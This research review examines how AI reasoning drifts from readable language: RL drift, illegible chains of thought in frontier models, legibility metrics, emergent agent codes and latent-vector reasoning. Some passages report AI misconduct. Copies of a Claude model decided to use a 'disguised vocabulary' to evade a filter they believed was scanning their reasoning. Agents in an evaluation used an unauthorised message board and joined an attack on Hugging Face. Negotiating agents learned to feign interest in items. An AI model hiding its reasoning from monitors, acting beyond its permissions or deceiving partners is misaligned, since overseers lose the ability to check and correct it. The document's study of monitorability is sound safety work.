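People and other animals solved problems long before anyone could read. Kean and colleagues cite evidence that children start to generalise from examples very early, using representations built from sensing and moving. They also describe language as more recent than the brain's systems for perception, memory and social reasoning. A person who loses language can still use these older systems. A language model has nothing similar, because it learned to reason by predicting text in which people had already put their reasoning into words.

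The way a system learns a skill doesn't determine how it carries the skill out. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned arithmetic from human text, yet it adds 36 and 59 by a method quite unlike the one taught in school. The difference in origins therefore weakens the comparison with people, but it doesn't show that models need words.

Knowing why the brain keeps language and logic apart would help us judge whether the human evidence applies to language models. Kean and colleagues ask whether the two tasks make this separation inevitable or it is an accident of evolution, and suggest using neural networks to find out. We could infer little about machines from an accident of evolution. If the tasks make the separation inevitable, models should tend to develop it too, but the mixed results so far don't show that they reliably do.

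Kean and colleagues suggest that natural language is a poor medium for strict logic because it is vague and ambiguous, an explanation that would also apply to machines. They cite studies in which language models did much better when they translated problems into logical formulas and passed these to a separate program to solve. But the formulas are written symbols too, and people can learn to read them. The studies are therefore evidence for using precise notation instead of ordinary English. They don't show that hidden reasoning works better than written reasoning.

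### Where the intermediate results go

A person who loses language can still keep a partial result in mind by other means, such as spatial memory. In a standard transformer, a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a token. Taking away a model's chain of thought is therefore more like taking away much of a person's working memory than like giving them aphasia.

Kean and colleagues accept that people can use words to store partial results, which is much the same job that a chain of thought does for a model. In the terms used for human thought, the chain is a tool rather than the format of each step. People can often manage without such a tool, but a standard transformer can't if the problem has too many steps.

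However, the stored results don't have to be in words. Varley's three patients could write out the steps of their sums in digits. They are perhaps the closest human parallel to a model that depends on written tokens but not on natural language.

### How far the human evidence reaches

The human evidence bears directly on only one of the three senses of "must". It refutes the claim that reasoning as such requires natural language. Experiments on the internals of models support the same conclusion, since a model can take at least a few reasoning steps without writing anything. The human evidence doesn't show that today's models could reason at length without tokens, because that depends on their architecture.

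The patients' cases also leave open whether models will keep using words. S.A. and G.S. show that an adult brain can reason without language, but they don't show what a training process will produce. Healthy people presumably have the same ability, and many of them still talk to themselves for much of the day. Models might likewise keep using words they don't need.

The human evidence matters to developers mainly because it means they can't assume a model's reasoning will be readable. They have to decide whether to protect that readability, and they can't learn from brain studies how valuable protecting it would be.

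## How written reasoning drifts away from ordinary language

A model that has to write tokens doesn't have to write good English. How long it keeps writing ordinary prose during reinforcement learning depends on the rewards. A reward based only on the final answer does nothing to encourage ordinary prose. A penalty on length discourages it, because full sentences take more tokens than notes. A reward for readable language encourages it, but may make the model less accurate.

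### What an answer-only reward permits

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define linguistic drift as the distance between how a model writes and how people would write in response to the same prompt:

$$\text{Drift} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,\,y} P(z,y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y \mid x)}{\pi(z,y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *z* the chain of thought and *y* the answer. *P* is the probability that people would write that chain and answer, and π is the probability that the model will. Nobody can calculate *P* for real text, but the definition makes a proof possible.

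Sullivan and Koller prove that a reward based only on the final answer permits unlimited drift. Suppose people word a certain step in the usual way 90% of the time and in an odd way 10% of the time. If training swaps these percentages in the model, the drift is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln (1/9), or about 1.8. If the usual wording falls to one attempt in a thousand, the drift is about 5.9, and it grows without limit as that wording disappears. The expected reward is the total probability of reaching the right answer by any chain of reasoning, so it stays the same throughout if both wordings lead to the right answer equally often.

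Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, limits how far the model's written reasoning can drift. The examples include the reasoning, so a model whose wording strays too far from them gets a worse training score.

The proof shows only that drift is possible. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the model's starting point, which Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) call "RL's Razor". Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift is a side effect of learning something new. When training only makes a model more reliable at problems it can already solve, its prose stays in ordinary language, but when the model has to discover a new method, its wording is likely to change along with its reasoning.

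### How a phrase acquires a private use

After reinforcement learning on school word problems, one of Sullivan and Koller's small models confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, although the problem never gave the dog's price. An invented version of the problem shows how this confusion could become a habit. Grooming costs 30 dollars a visit, the owner goes four times a year, and the model must give the yearly cost.

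1. The model makes 16 attempts. In a few of them it happens to write "the dog costs 30" where a person would write "each visit costs 30".
2. These attempts go on to multiply 30 by 4 and get 120. If the phrase turns up more often in right attempts than in wrong ones, even by luck, training makes it more likely.
3. The model now writes the phrase more often and gets more practice at calculating from it. It learns to treat the number after "the dog costs" as the price of a service.
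4. The phrase now works reliably for the model, and the reward gives it no reason to go back to the clearer one. A new reader will think that someone bought a dog.

Sullivan and Koller tested their hypothesis on three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each one on word problems by reinforcement learning and, separately, by imitation of written solutions, and repeated every run with five random seeds. They then gave three other models part of each chain of reasoning, from none of it up to nine tenths, without the question, and had them predict the trained model's answer. In a second test, they used predictors that had the same starting model and training method as the trained model but a different seed.

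| Model | Accuracy before and after reinforcement learning | Legibility gap, other models reading | Legibility gap, sister runs reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8%, then 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3%, then 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61%, then 79% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

A negative gap means that chains from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than chains from imitation. The first accuracy figure includes problems that the untrained model solved before going on to write new questions. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, and its chains stayed as easy to follow as those from imitation. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and their chains were harder to follow. Separate training runs of the same model also had more trouble following one another's chains for Llama and Gemma, so each run seems to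 have drifted in its own direction.

The pattern fits the hypothesis, but three models are too few to establish it, and Qwen may differ from the other two in ways unrelated to how new the task was. The comparison models imitated tidy solutions, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning made any model less readable than it had been. Because the readers never saw the question, a chain in perfect English would also score badly if it left out facts given in the question.

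### What a length penalty removes

Rewarding a model for short chains of thought encourages it to leave out steps. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that, in the extreme case, the chain contains only what the model cannot work out in its activations. A model that can add two-digit numbers in one forward pass does not need to write the sum down, even if a weaker reader needs to see it.

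Models can also read notes that people can't. Sullivan and Koller report that Zhu and colleagues (2026) prompted models with no special training for the task to compress text until people couldn't read it, and that the models could still use it almost as well. So text can lose its grammar and most of its ordinary words and still serve as working memory, and a length penalty during training favors this kind of compression.

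### Cases, from mild to severe

In early 2025, DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English with Chinese in its reasoning. This is the mildest case of drift and may not be drift at all. Sullivan and Koller note that bilingual people also switch languages as they talk, and a reader who knows both languages could follow the reasoning. The mixing matters mainly because the reward that curbed it made R1 perform slightly worse.

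In *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, Jose (2025) used an AI judge to look for meaningless text and found passages of apparent nonsense inside otherwise valid reasoning from frontier models. Sullivan and Koller report that removing these passages considerably harmed the models' performance, so the models seem to have depended in some way on text that a person would have skipped as noise.

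OpenAI's models have a recognisable vocabulary of their own. Apollo Research described how o3 used words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "marinade" where their dictionary meanings make no sense. Because these are common English words, a reader may first suspect a clumsy sentence and only later realise that the word serves another purpose, or none. GPT-5 used similarly odd language during an evaluation by the research organisation METR. Sullivan and Koller reproduce an excerpt in which "forging above" and "Ear illusions" come before the clear phrase "Now final code steps".

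The most extreme published example is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a single model released with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models. The text is often telegraphic or full of jargon, and on rare occasions almost completely illegible. When Anthropic used other models to review several hundred thousand transcripts from training, it found the worst text in a few tasks with very long attempts. In a card puzzle near the end of training, most long attempts began in understandable language and gradually stopped making sense.

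One passage joins cards, arrows, capitals and skull emojis with hyphens, and includes the German curse "verdammt". Some of it can be deciphered with effort. "K♣→t2" seems to mean that the king of clubs goes on the second column, "9♥-celled" that the nine of hearts is in a spare cell, and "{6♠ J♦ 9♥}-FULL" that three cards have filled the cells. Other parts are much harder to decipher. The model typically returned to more normal language shortly before it called a tool or replied to a person, so someone who saw only its messages would have had no sign of the unusual language that came before.

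Anthropic also had a judge model score about 2,900 simulated sessions for "un-human-like thinking text that is difficult to follow". Mythos 5 scored clearly worse than the three earlier Claude models. On unfaithful reasoning, it scored about the same as two of them and much better than the third, so its text had become harder to read without becoming noticeably more misleading. An earlier Claude model reviewed the assessment for Anthropic and listed legibility among the regressions. It added that Anthropic had expected some of these regressions, without specifying which, because of decisions that improved the model in other ways.

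Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that illegible reasoning was slightly more common in these models than in Claude Opus 5 but less common than in Mythos 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's tests, so a more capable model's reasoning isn't necessarily harder to read.

### Ways to score legibility

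All such comparisons depend on the reader. The most common method is to ask a capable model to grade the reasoning, as Emmons and colleagues do on a scale from 0 to 4. This takes little work and measures something fairly close to what people mean by "readable". But a capable grader may fill in missing steps and still give a good grade to a chain that a weaker monitor couldn't follow.

Roytburg and colleagues measured how useful a model's written reasoning is to weaker models. They collected 84,396 reasoning chains from 12 open reasoning models, on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave two small models longer and longer openings of each chain, up to the whole chain, and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. The average over all these lengths is the chain's "transfer utility". They used only problems that all 12 models had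 solved, so that differences in correctness would not affect the comparison.

| Model that wrote the chains | Its own accuracy | Rank for transfer utility, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

More accurate models tended to write less useful chains, but the correlation was only −0.39. Kimi-K2-Thinking is a clear exception, with the third-highest accuracy and the most useful chains. Chain length explains little of this relationship, since adjusting for it barely changed the correlation.

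A chain could also get a high score by stating the answer at the start. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only the text before the right answer first appeared, and the ranking stayed much the same. They also measured whether the small models' successes were spread evenly along the chain or came in a burst. Chains that scored well on transfer utility tended to do worse on this measure.

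Transfer utility depends on a chain's thoroughness as much as on its language. A terse chain in flawless English would score badly if it skipped steps that the small models needed, and a long, repetitive one could score well, as Kimi-K2-Thinking's did. Transfer utility is therefore a poor measure of drift alone, but it is useful for oversight because a monitor needs both familiar words and enough steps. The scores predicted with some success whether weak monitors could check a chain in maths and logic, but they were less useful for chains that depend mostly on facts.

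### Training a model to be followed

The same idea can serve as a reward. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called REMUL. A "speaker" model writes a chain of thought and an answer. Three "listener" models from different families each continue the reasoning three times, starting from the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the chain's lines, and give their own answers. The speaker earns a point each time a listener reaches the speaker's answer, even if that answer is wrong, so a chain can earn up to nine points.

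This reward alone made the reasoning easier to follow but the answers less accurate. Adding a reward for correct answers didn't fix the problem, because the two rewards interfered with each other. REMUL therefore trains the speaker on the listeners' reward first, then fine-tunes it on correct answers without applying a direct training signal to the words of the reasoning.

The table gives averages over four sets of reasoning problems for Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model. A grader model scored legibility with the prompt from Emmons and colleagues, and the scores appear to be out of 100.

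| Training | Legibility | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 51.3% |
| Reward for right answers only | 91.1 | 54.0% |
| Reward for being followed only | 94.7 | 48.1% |
| Both rewards at once | 93.2 | 49.8% |
| REMUL | 94.1 | 53.0% |

REMUL more than recovered the legibility that answer-only training had lost, but its accuracy was about one percentage point lower than with answer-only training. It also made the model slightly more likely to acknowledge when a hint in the question had changed its answer. When three copies of the speaker replaced the different kinds of listener, accuracy hardly changed but most of the gain in acknowledging hints disappeared, at least on the two sets of problems the researchers checked.

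These results are encouraging, but the model was already highly legible before training, which moved its score by only a point or two in either direction. The experiment doesn't show that REMUL could make reasoning as strange as Claude's on the card puzzle legible again, or prevent such drift in a much longer training run. The listeners are also models, and a chain of reasoning that three models can follow may still be hard for a person.

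Sullivan and Koller prove that, for any limit on drift, a looser limit would allow a higher expected reward. Their definition of drift covers the answer as well as the chain of thought, so the proof doesn't show that readable reasoning must make models perform worse. Suppose people get a question right 60% of the time and a model gets it right 99.9% of the time. Even if the model reasons in plain English throughout, the difference in answers alone amounts to a drift of about 2.1, more than the 1.8 from swapping the two wordings earlier.

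Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all of the drift in their proof could be in the answers. They reply that on a problem people usually get wrong, a model with human-like reasoning would have to write mistaken steps followed by a correct answer, so the steps could no longer have their ordinary meaning. But a model could write correct steps in plain English that few people would have thought of, and this would also be drift under the theorem. Sullivan and Koller also don't show how much reward a model would lose under a given limit, and they have not yet tested their proof in experiments. For now, the small losses with R1 and REMUL are better evidence of how much keeping reasoning legible reduces performance.

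### Shorthand, residue or breakdown

Researchers disagree about what the strange text does for a model. It may be useful shorthand that the model can use but people can't understand. It may be residue that training kept because it happened to appear in successful attempts. Or it may have lost its meaning even for the model.

The card puzzle fits the first explanation fairly well. The passage is dense, repeats the same notation, and seems to track where the cards are. Jose's result also suggests that illegible text can be useful, since removing it lowered performance. But removing text could lower performance even if the text meant nothing. Even rows of dots can help a model, and a chain of thought with gaps may confuse a model simply because it looks unlike anything from training.

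Residue is a better explanation for odd wording that saves no effort. A harmless verbal tic can survive alongside the reasoning that earned the reward. Users of Anthropic's models call the models' style "Claudish" and have built a translator for it. In their example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" becomes "Only owners can merge". The original is about twice as long as the translation, so it can hardly be an abbreviation. Repetitions such as o3's "disclaim disclaim" may have a similar origin.

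The main evidence for a breakdown is when the text goes wrong. Claude's reasoning about the card puzzle got worse over long attempts, and the published passage hits repeated dead ends before finishing in a drawn-out scream. A model that is stuck in a situation unlike most of its training might well produce useless text. But Claude could still return to normal English when it had to act or reply, which makes a general collapse unlikely, though it doesn't show that the garbled part had content.

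Different explanations may be right for different words in the same passage. In the card puzzle, the notation seems most likely to be shorthand and the emojis residue. The OpenAI vocabulary is harder to judge, since a word like "vantage" may or may not have a stable private use. Deliberate concealment is also possible, though these cases show little sign of it. Anthropic did record one incident in which a faulty set-up led copies of Mythos 5 to accidentally shut down one another's processes. Some of the copies wrongly concluded that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords, and decided to use a "disguised vocabulary".

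A monitor could ignore the unusual text if it is residue, or learn to read it from enough examples if it is a stable shorthand. But if large models behave like Sullivan and Koller's small ones, each training run will produce different habits of writing, and a monitor that has learned to read one model may have to start again with the next.

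## Codes and shorthand that models develop themselves

Messages that models invent for one another may never have had a human meaning, unlike drifted text, which began as human language. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) trained pairs of small neural networks to drive two simulated cars across a junction without colliding. Neither network could see the other's car, but each could send the other a vector of 64 numbers at every step. Nobody told the networks what the numbers should mean, and training shaped the messages only through success in the game. Andreas and colleagues suggested calling such messages "neuralese". Baronchelli (2026) recounts in *Neuralese in plain English* that people later used the word for models' private reasoning too, for instance in the scenario *AI 2027*, where "neuralese" memory lets a model think for longer without writing text.

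### Translating by what a listener would believe

Translation software usually learns from texts that exist in two languages, and no such texts exist for neuralese. Andreas and colleagues started instead from the idea that two messages mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Suppose the speaker is in situation $x_a$ and the listener can see $x_b$. After a message $z$, the listener should believe each possible $x_a$ with probability

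$$\beta_z(x_a) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\,p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x'} p(z \mid x')\,p(x', x_b)}$$

The method then measures how far apart the beliefs from two messages are:

$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{x_a} \beta_z(x_a)\,\ln\frac{\beta_z(x_a)}{\beta_{z'}(x_a)}\right]$$

The average is over situations in which both messages are likely. The sum is the same kind of distance that Sullivan and Koller use to measure drift. The best translation of a vector $z$ is the human phrase $z'$ with the lowest $q$.

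In a version of the paper's own example, the speaker sees a triangle, a hexagon or an octagon, all equally likely, and the listener sees nothing. The network sends one particular vector only for the hexagon. People playing the same game say only "few sides" or "many sides". They always say "few" for the triangle and "many" for the octagon, and say "many" for the hexagon nine times out of ten.

| Message | Belief in triangle | Belief in hexagon | Belief in octagon | Distance from the vector |
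|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's vector | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| "Many sides" | 0% | 47% | 53% | 0.75 |
| "Few sides" | 91% | 9% | 0% | 2.40 |

"Many sides" is the better translation, although it loses the difference between a hexagon and an octagon. Andreas and colleagues also considered judging a translation by what the listener does. Suppose the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small", and only the octagon is small. "Few sides" would then lead the listener to pull the right lever for the hexagon, but the listener would wrongly believe that the shape had few sides. They chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the networks as well as work with them.

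Andreas and colleagues recorded nearly 400 driving games between people, with more than 2,000 messages, to learn which phrases people used in which situations. A simulated human reader then saw a translated message and picked which of two situations it came from. The reader was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations and 77% for people's own messages. Translation worked better in simpler games about colours and birds.

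### The negotiating agents of 2017

In the same year, *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) reported that the messages of two negotiating agents trained at Facebook diverged from human language when training updated both agents. The agents had to divide a few books, hats and balls, and each had its own hidden values for the items. They first learned English by imitating 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised against a partner by reinforcement learning.

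SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) explains that the researchers changed the agents' training and did not shut anything down in panic. Newspapers had reported that Facebook shut down an AI in fear because it had invented a secret language. The paper reports that Lewis and colleagues kept one agent fixed as a model of a human negotiator and gave the other a round of practice on human dialogues after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. The resulting agents then negotiated with people, few of whom seemed to realise that they were talking to a machine.

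The fixed partner probably helped because it couldn't learn new usages. If both agents are learning, an odd phrase can become useful as soon as both treat it the same way. A fixed partner that has learned only how people negotiate won't respond to it. REMUL's mixed group of listeners may have worked better than copies of the speaker for a similar reason.

Some of the agents still learned to deceive when they were restricted to English. They feigned interest in an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could later "concede" it.

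### Codes without reusable parts

English is compositional, which means its words keep their meanings when people combine them in new ways. Someone who knows "green" and "square" can understand "green square" without having seen one. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) tested whether invented codes have this property.

One agent saw an object with a colour, a style and a shape. Each property had four possible values, so there were 64 objects. The other agent had to find out two of these properties, such as the colour and the shape. It could ask two questions, and each question and each reply was a single symbol. Both agents started with no language and trained on 80% of the objects.

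When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies together as a code for the whole object. For example, 14 followed by 31 meant a red filled triangle, as did 40 followed by 1. This worked almost perfectly on the training objects but only 25.6% of the time on new ones, which had no code yet.

Kottur and colleagues then allowed three symbols for questions and 12 for answers, enough for one symbol per property and one per value. The agents still didn't use them that way, and the meaning of the second answer depended on the first. A compositional code appeared only when the answering agent had just four symbols and no memory of the previous question. The questioning agent then used X to ask for the colour, Y for the shape and Z for the style, and the answer 1 to a question about colour always meant blue.

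A catalogue with a separate entry for each object earned the agents just as much reward on the training objects as a compositional code, so they had no reason to prefer the compositional code until the restrictions made the alternatives unworkable. The difference matters a lot to anyone trying to read the code, because knowing one catalogue entry doesn't help with the next. In the compositional code, three questions and 12 answers are enough to describe any of the 64 objects, including ones the reader has never come across.

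Researchers are still studying what makes a code compositional when models develop it themselves, for example in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026). The agents in that paper start without a language, whereas a language model already knows English, so it can build new expressions from familiar parts.

### Teaching a model 64 new symbols

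A developer can also deliberately replace a model's written reasoning with a code. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes a method called abstract chain of thought, which adds 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary, with labels such as A, B and AA. Each token starts as a random vector, and the model learns to use it only through training.

1. The model sees a question, a chain of thought in English, a string of the new symbols and the answer. In the first round the symbols are random. The vectors at the symbol positions can take in information from the English, but the model can't look back at the English when it learns to produce the answer. Anything useful in the English therefore has to reach the answer through the symbol positions.
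2. The researchers remove the English. The model now produces symbols from the question alone, and learns to give the right answer after them.
3. They repeat both steps twice more.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards strings of symbols that lead to good answers, using the same kind of comparison within a group of attempts as DeepSeek-R1. Another model scores the answers.

The table compares the finished method with reinforcement learning on ordinary written reasoning. Both were tested on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The token counts include both the reasoning and the answer.

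| Test | Accuracy with words | Tokens | Accuracy with symbols | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 92.6% | 1,671 | 90.8% | 144 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 51.5% | 1,382 | 50.5% | 174 |
| Harder competition maths (AIME 2025) | 25.6% | 9,343 | 24.4% | 3,438 |

On MATH-500, the model kept nearly all its accuracy while using less than a tenth of the tokens. A smaller model from IBM did slightly better with symbols than with words. Token savings this large give developers a commercial reason to use such a code.

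The AIME result is less impressive than it looks. Ramji and colleagues let the model write at most 128 symbols, so well over 3,000 of its 3,438 tokens must have been ordinary text in the answer. The model apparently still did much of its reasoning in words on the hardest problems. They also switched off the models' built-in thinking mode, so the comparison excludes the best written reasoning these models can produce.

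The symbols seem to carry information, because shuffling them lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the original model's score. But each symbol is chosen from only 64, so it conveys at most 6 bits, and 128 of them can hold no more information than about 45 ordinary tokens could.

The symbols in this code became useful only after the model had learned to compress English reasoning into them. Reward alone did not create the code. When the researchers skipped the first three steps and went straight to reinforcement learning, the model scored 82.0%, slightly below where it started. This is good evidence that a model can do without words after such training, but not that models will abandon words for a code by themselves.

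*When LLMs Develop Languages* has several models invent compact notations for reasoning. The method keeps whichever notations give correct answers in the fewest tokens, whether or not people can read them.

### Shorthand between agents

Groups of language models can also develop shorthand without any change to their training. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes controlled experiments, including one scenario in which an agent has to describe a sick alien's symptoms to a doctor, and the alien gets worse if the exchange takes too long. Under this kind of pressure, the agents developed ways of writing that people struggle to follow.

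The best-known case is less controlled. Emergence, a New York company, puts agents in a simulated town for weeks. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) defend this length in *Emergence World*, arguing that short tests miss behaviour that takes time to develop. Fernández de Lis (2026) reported on the second experiment for El País in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*. Emergence ran eight copies of the town for 16 days, with ten agents in each. Seven towns each used a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the eighth used a mixture. The agents had more than 120 tools, real news and New York's weather.

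Nobody asked the agents to coin expressions, but several caught on.

| Expression | What it came to mean | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| "ledger remembers who" | No action will go unpunished | Nearly 5,000 |
| "cold read" | An independent check that settles a dispute | 1,472 |
| "name-first" | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it | 1,065 |
| "clean null" | A verified absence of any signal, which counts as evidence | 863 |

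According to Fernández de Lis, the share of messages that the researchers could not follow approached 55% in the Gemini town and 50% in the GPT town and exceeded 40% in the Claude town, but stayed below 5% almost throughout in the Qwen and Mistral towns. Emergence ran each town only once, so these results don't establish that some models are more prone to private language than others. A few catchy phrases early on might have caused much of the difference.

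Headlines went further, with Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) calling the language secret and El País attributing a motive to the agents. Northeastern Global News' *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026) used the milder words "dialects" and "jargon". Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, objects that nobody has shown the agents inventing an entirely new language or deliberately hiding what they said. Some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical terms that didn't clearly refer to anything.

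The shorthand that models develop seems best described as jargon. A Claude agent wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", which is baffling to a reader who doesn't know that "cold hands" are independent reviewers. It means that the paper improved with each review. Because the grammar is ordinary English, SmarterArticles calls such sentences compression rather than a cipher. That account doesn't cover every case, since Emergence's researchers could not interpret phrases such as "mouthless action-change". Whatever the shorthand is called, it is a problem for a supervisor who can't follow half the messages.

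### Plain English with private meanings

Baronchelli describes agents giving ordinary words meanings of their own, which is harder for a reader to notice than a strange phrase. In one experiment, groups of ten agents played a guessing game with six objects that had no distinguishing features. Agents using the Qwen model labelled the objects "red", "green" and so on, although they had no information about colour. Near the end of a follow-up with 20 new groups, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time. Agents from different groups did so 16% of the time, even after the researchers had matched up the objects to make agreement as high as possible.

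Someone reading these messages would wrongly assume that "red" meant red. A grader would probably find the messages legible, and a monitor for unusual text would not flag them. The words also meant different things in different groups, so learning one group's usage would be little help in understanding another's.

This also happens outside such games, but only to a limited extent. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli, 2026) tracked newly coined names through 2,557,395 messages from simulated towns, grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few became shared. Shorter names spread more often in the towns and on the social network.

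Some names that spread had practical effects. In one town, an agent built "clean null" into a grading tool as a result code. During an OpenAI security evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and some took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. They used HOLD and VETO to try to pause or block actions that affected shared infrastructure. A reader could guess roughly what these words meant, but would have to see how other agents responded to know whether VETO was a binding order or only an objection.

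### When use reveals meaning

Baronchelli advises reading agents' words alongside their actions. The translation method of Andreas and colleagues does this precisely, and it shows that the reader needs a record of the situations in which agents sent each message, as well as human words for the same situations. Each expression must also appear often enough, with a steady enough meaning, for a pattern to emerge. "Clean null" meets these conditions fairly well, but an expression that appears once or twice does not, and neither does a catalogue number for an object the reader has never seen the agents discuss.

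When people have no equivalent concept, the method still returns the nearest phrase. In the shapes example, someone who read only "many sides" would not know that the network had identified a hexagon. They could infer from the distance of 0.75 that the phrase is an imperfect match, but not what it leaves out.

A code that a model uses only for its own reasoning is harder to decipher than one that agents use with each other. Agents in a town act on their messages in ways that others can see. When a model writes abstract symbols while solving a maths problem, each symbol corresponds to a partial result inside the computation, which no log records. Researchers could compare the symbols across problems with known steps, or swap one symbol for another and see how the answer changes. Even a complete dictionary might not be enough, because the model's later computation draws on the activations at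 each symbol's position as well as on the symbol. The same string of symbols could therefore contribute different information to the answer after different questions.

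## Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A model that reasons in a code of 64 symbols still has to reduce each step to one symbol before taking the next. It could instead pass on the vector from which it would have chosen the symbol. Some designs do this instead of writing out words, some run the same layers several times before each word, and some pass on a vector along with each word. The usual reason for trying these designs is that a token carries very little information.

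### The bandwidth argument

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens and uses vectors of 8,192 numbers, each stored in 16 bits. Choosing one token takes 17 yes-or-no decisions, so a token can carry at most 17 bits. A vector takes up 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits (the match with the vocabulary size is a coincidence). In theory, the vector can hold about 7,700 times as much information as the token.

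*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the written token as a narrow channel, and the only one that carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom.

A model can use far fewer than 131,072 bits, however. Two vectors that differ only in their last digits must lead to the same next step, or rounding errors would change the model's reasoning. When Wang and colleagues recomputed a model's stored activations from the same recorded vectors, but for all positions at once instead of one after another, the results differed by about 1%. If the vectors themselves are that noisy, each number can hold 6 or 7 meaningful bits. The model must also have learned to store information in the vector and retrieve it, and ordinary training shapes the top vector mainly to predict one token. *Reflections on Neuralese*, a forum essay, also predicts that practical systems will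 fall well short of the theoretical ratio. Coconut, the best-known method of reasoning in vectors, used a third to a tenth as many steps as the written reasoning it replaced, a useful saving but far smaller than 7,700 to one.

Tokens also have an advantage over vectors, because choosing a token removes small errors. If noise slightly changes the top vector, the model will usually still choose "95", and the next pass starts without the noise. If the model passes on the vector itself, the error goes with it, and such errors can build up over hundreds of steps.

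Another advantage of reasoning in words is that people have written down a great deal of it, while no collection of good reasoning in vectors exists. In Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, the computer scientist Luke Zettlemoyer points out that models can learn any pattern of reasoning that occurs in text, and warns that vectors may open up many possibilities that don't help.

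Text is also faster to train on. The software already has every token of a training document, so it can process all the positions at once. If the input at position 50 is a vector that the model has to compute at position 49, the software must process the positions one after another.

Finally, software picks tokens partly at random, so 16 attempts at a problem will differ. Reinforcement learning of the kind used for DeepSeek-R1 compares these attempts. A vector passed directly to the next step is the same every time unless someone adds noise. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, cites a result that written reasoning remains better for problems that require random sampling.

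### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". They give the brain-imaging studies of the language network as part of their motivation. The method works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and a marker that switches it to reasoning in vectors.
2. It runs a forward pass. The software takes the top-layer vector at the last position and, without choosing a token, uses that vector as the input at the next position.
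3. This repeats a fixed number of times.
4. A second marker switches the model back to words, and it writes the answer.

An ordinary model has never received its own top-layer vectors as input, so it has to learn to use them. Hao and colleagues start training with written solutions, then replace the steps with vectors in stages, using two vectors per step for maths. For the problem in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, the stages would look like this:

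| Stage | What comes between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| Start | 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9 |
| First replacement | Two vectors, then 3 + 6 = 9 |
| Second replacement | Four vectors |

The training loss covers only the remaining text, so the vectors don't have to reproduce "23 − 20 = 3" as long as they help the model predict what follows. Still, when Hao and colleagues converted the first vector of a maths solution into tokens, the result often matched an intermediate value in the calculation.

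They tested the method on GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The table compares the method with other ways of training the same model. A "pause token" is a blank filler, like the dots in the 3SUM experiment.

| Between question and answer | School maths (GSM8k) | Logic (ProntoQA) | Harder logic (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
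| Vectors, introduced in stages (Coconut) | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Pause tokens, introduced in stages | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Nothing, after removing the steps in stages | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
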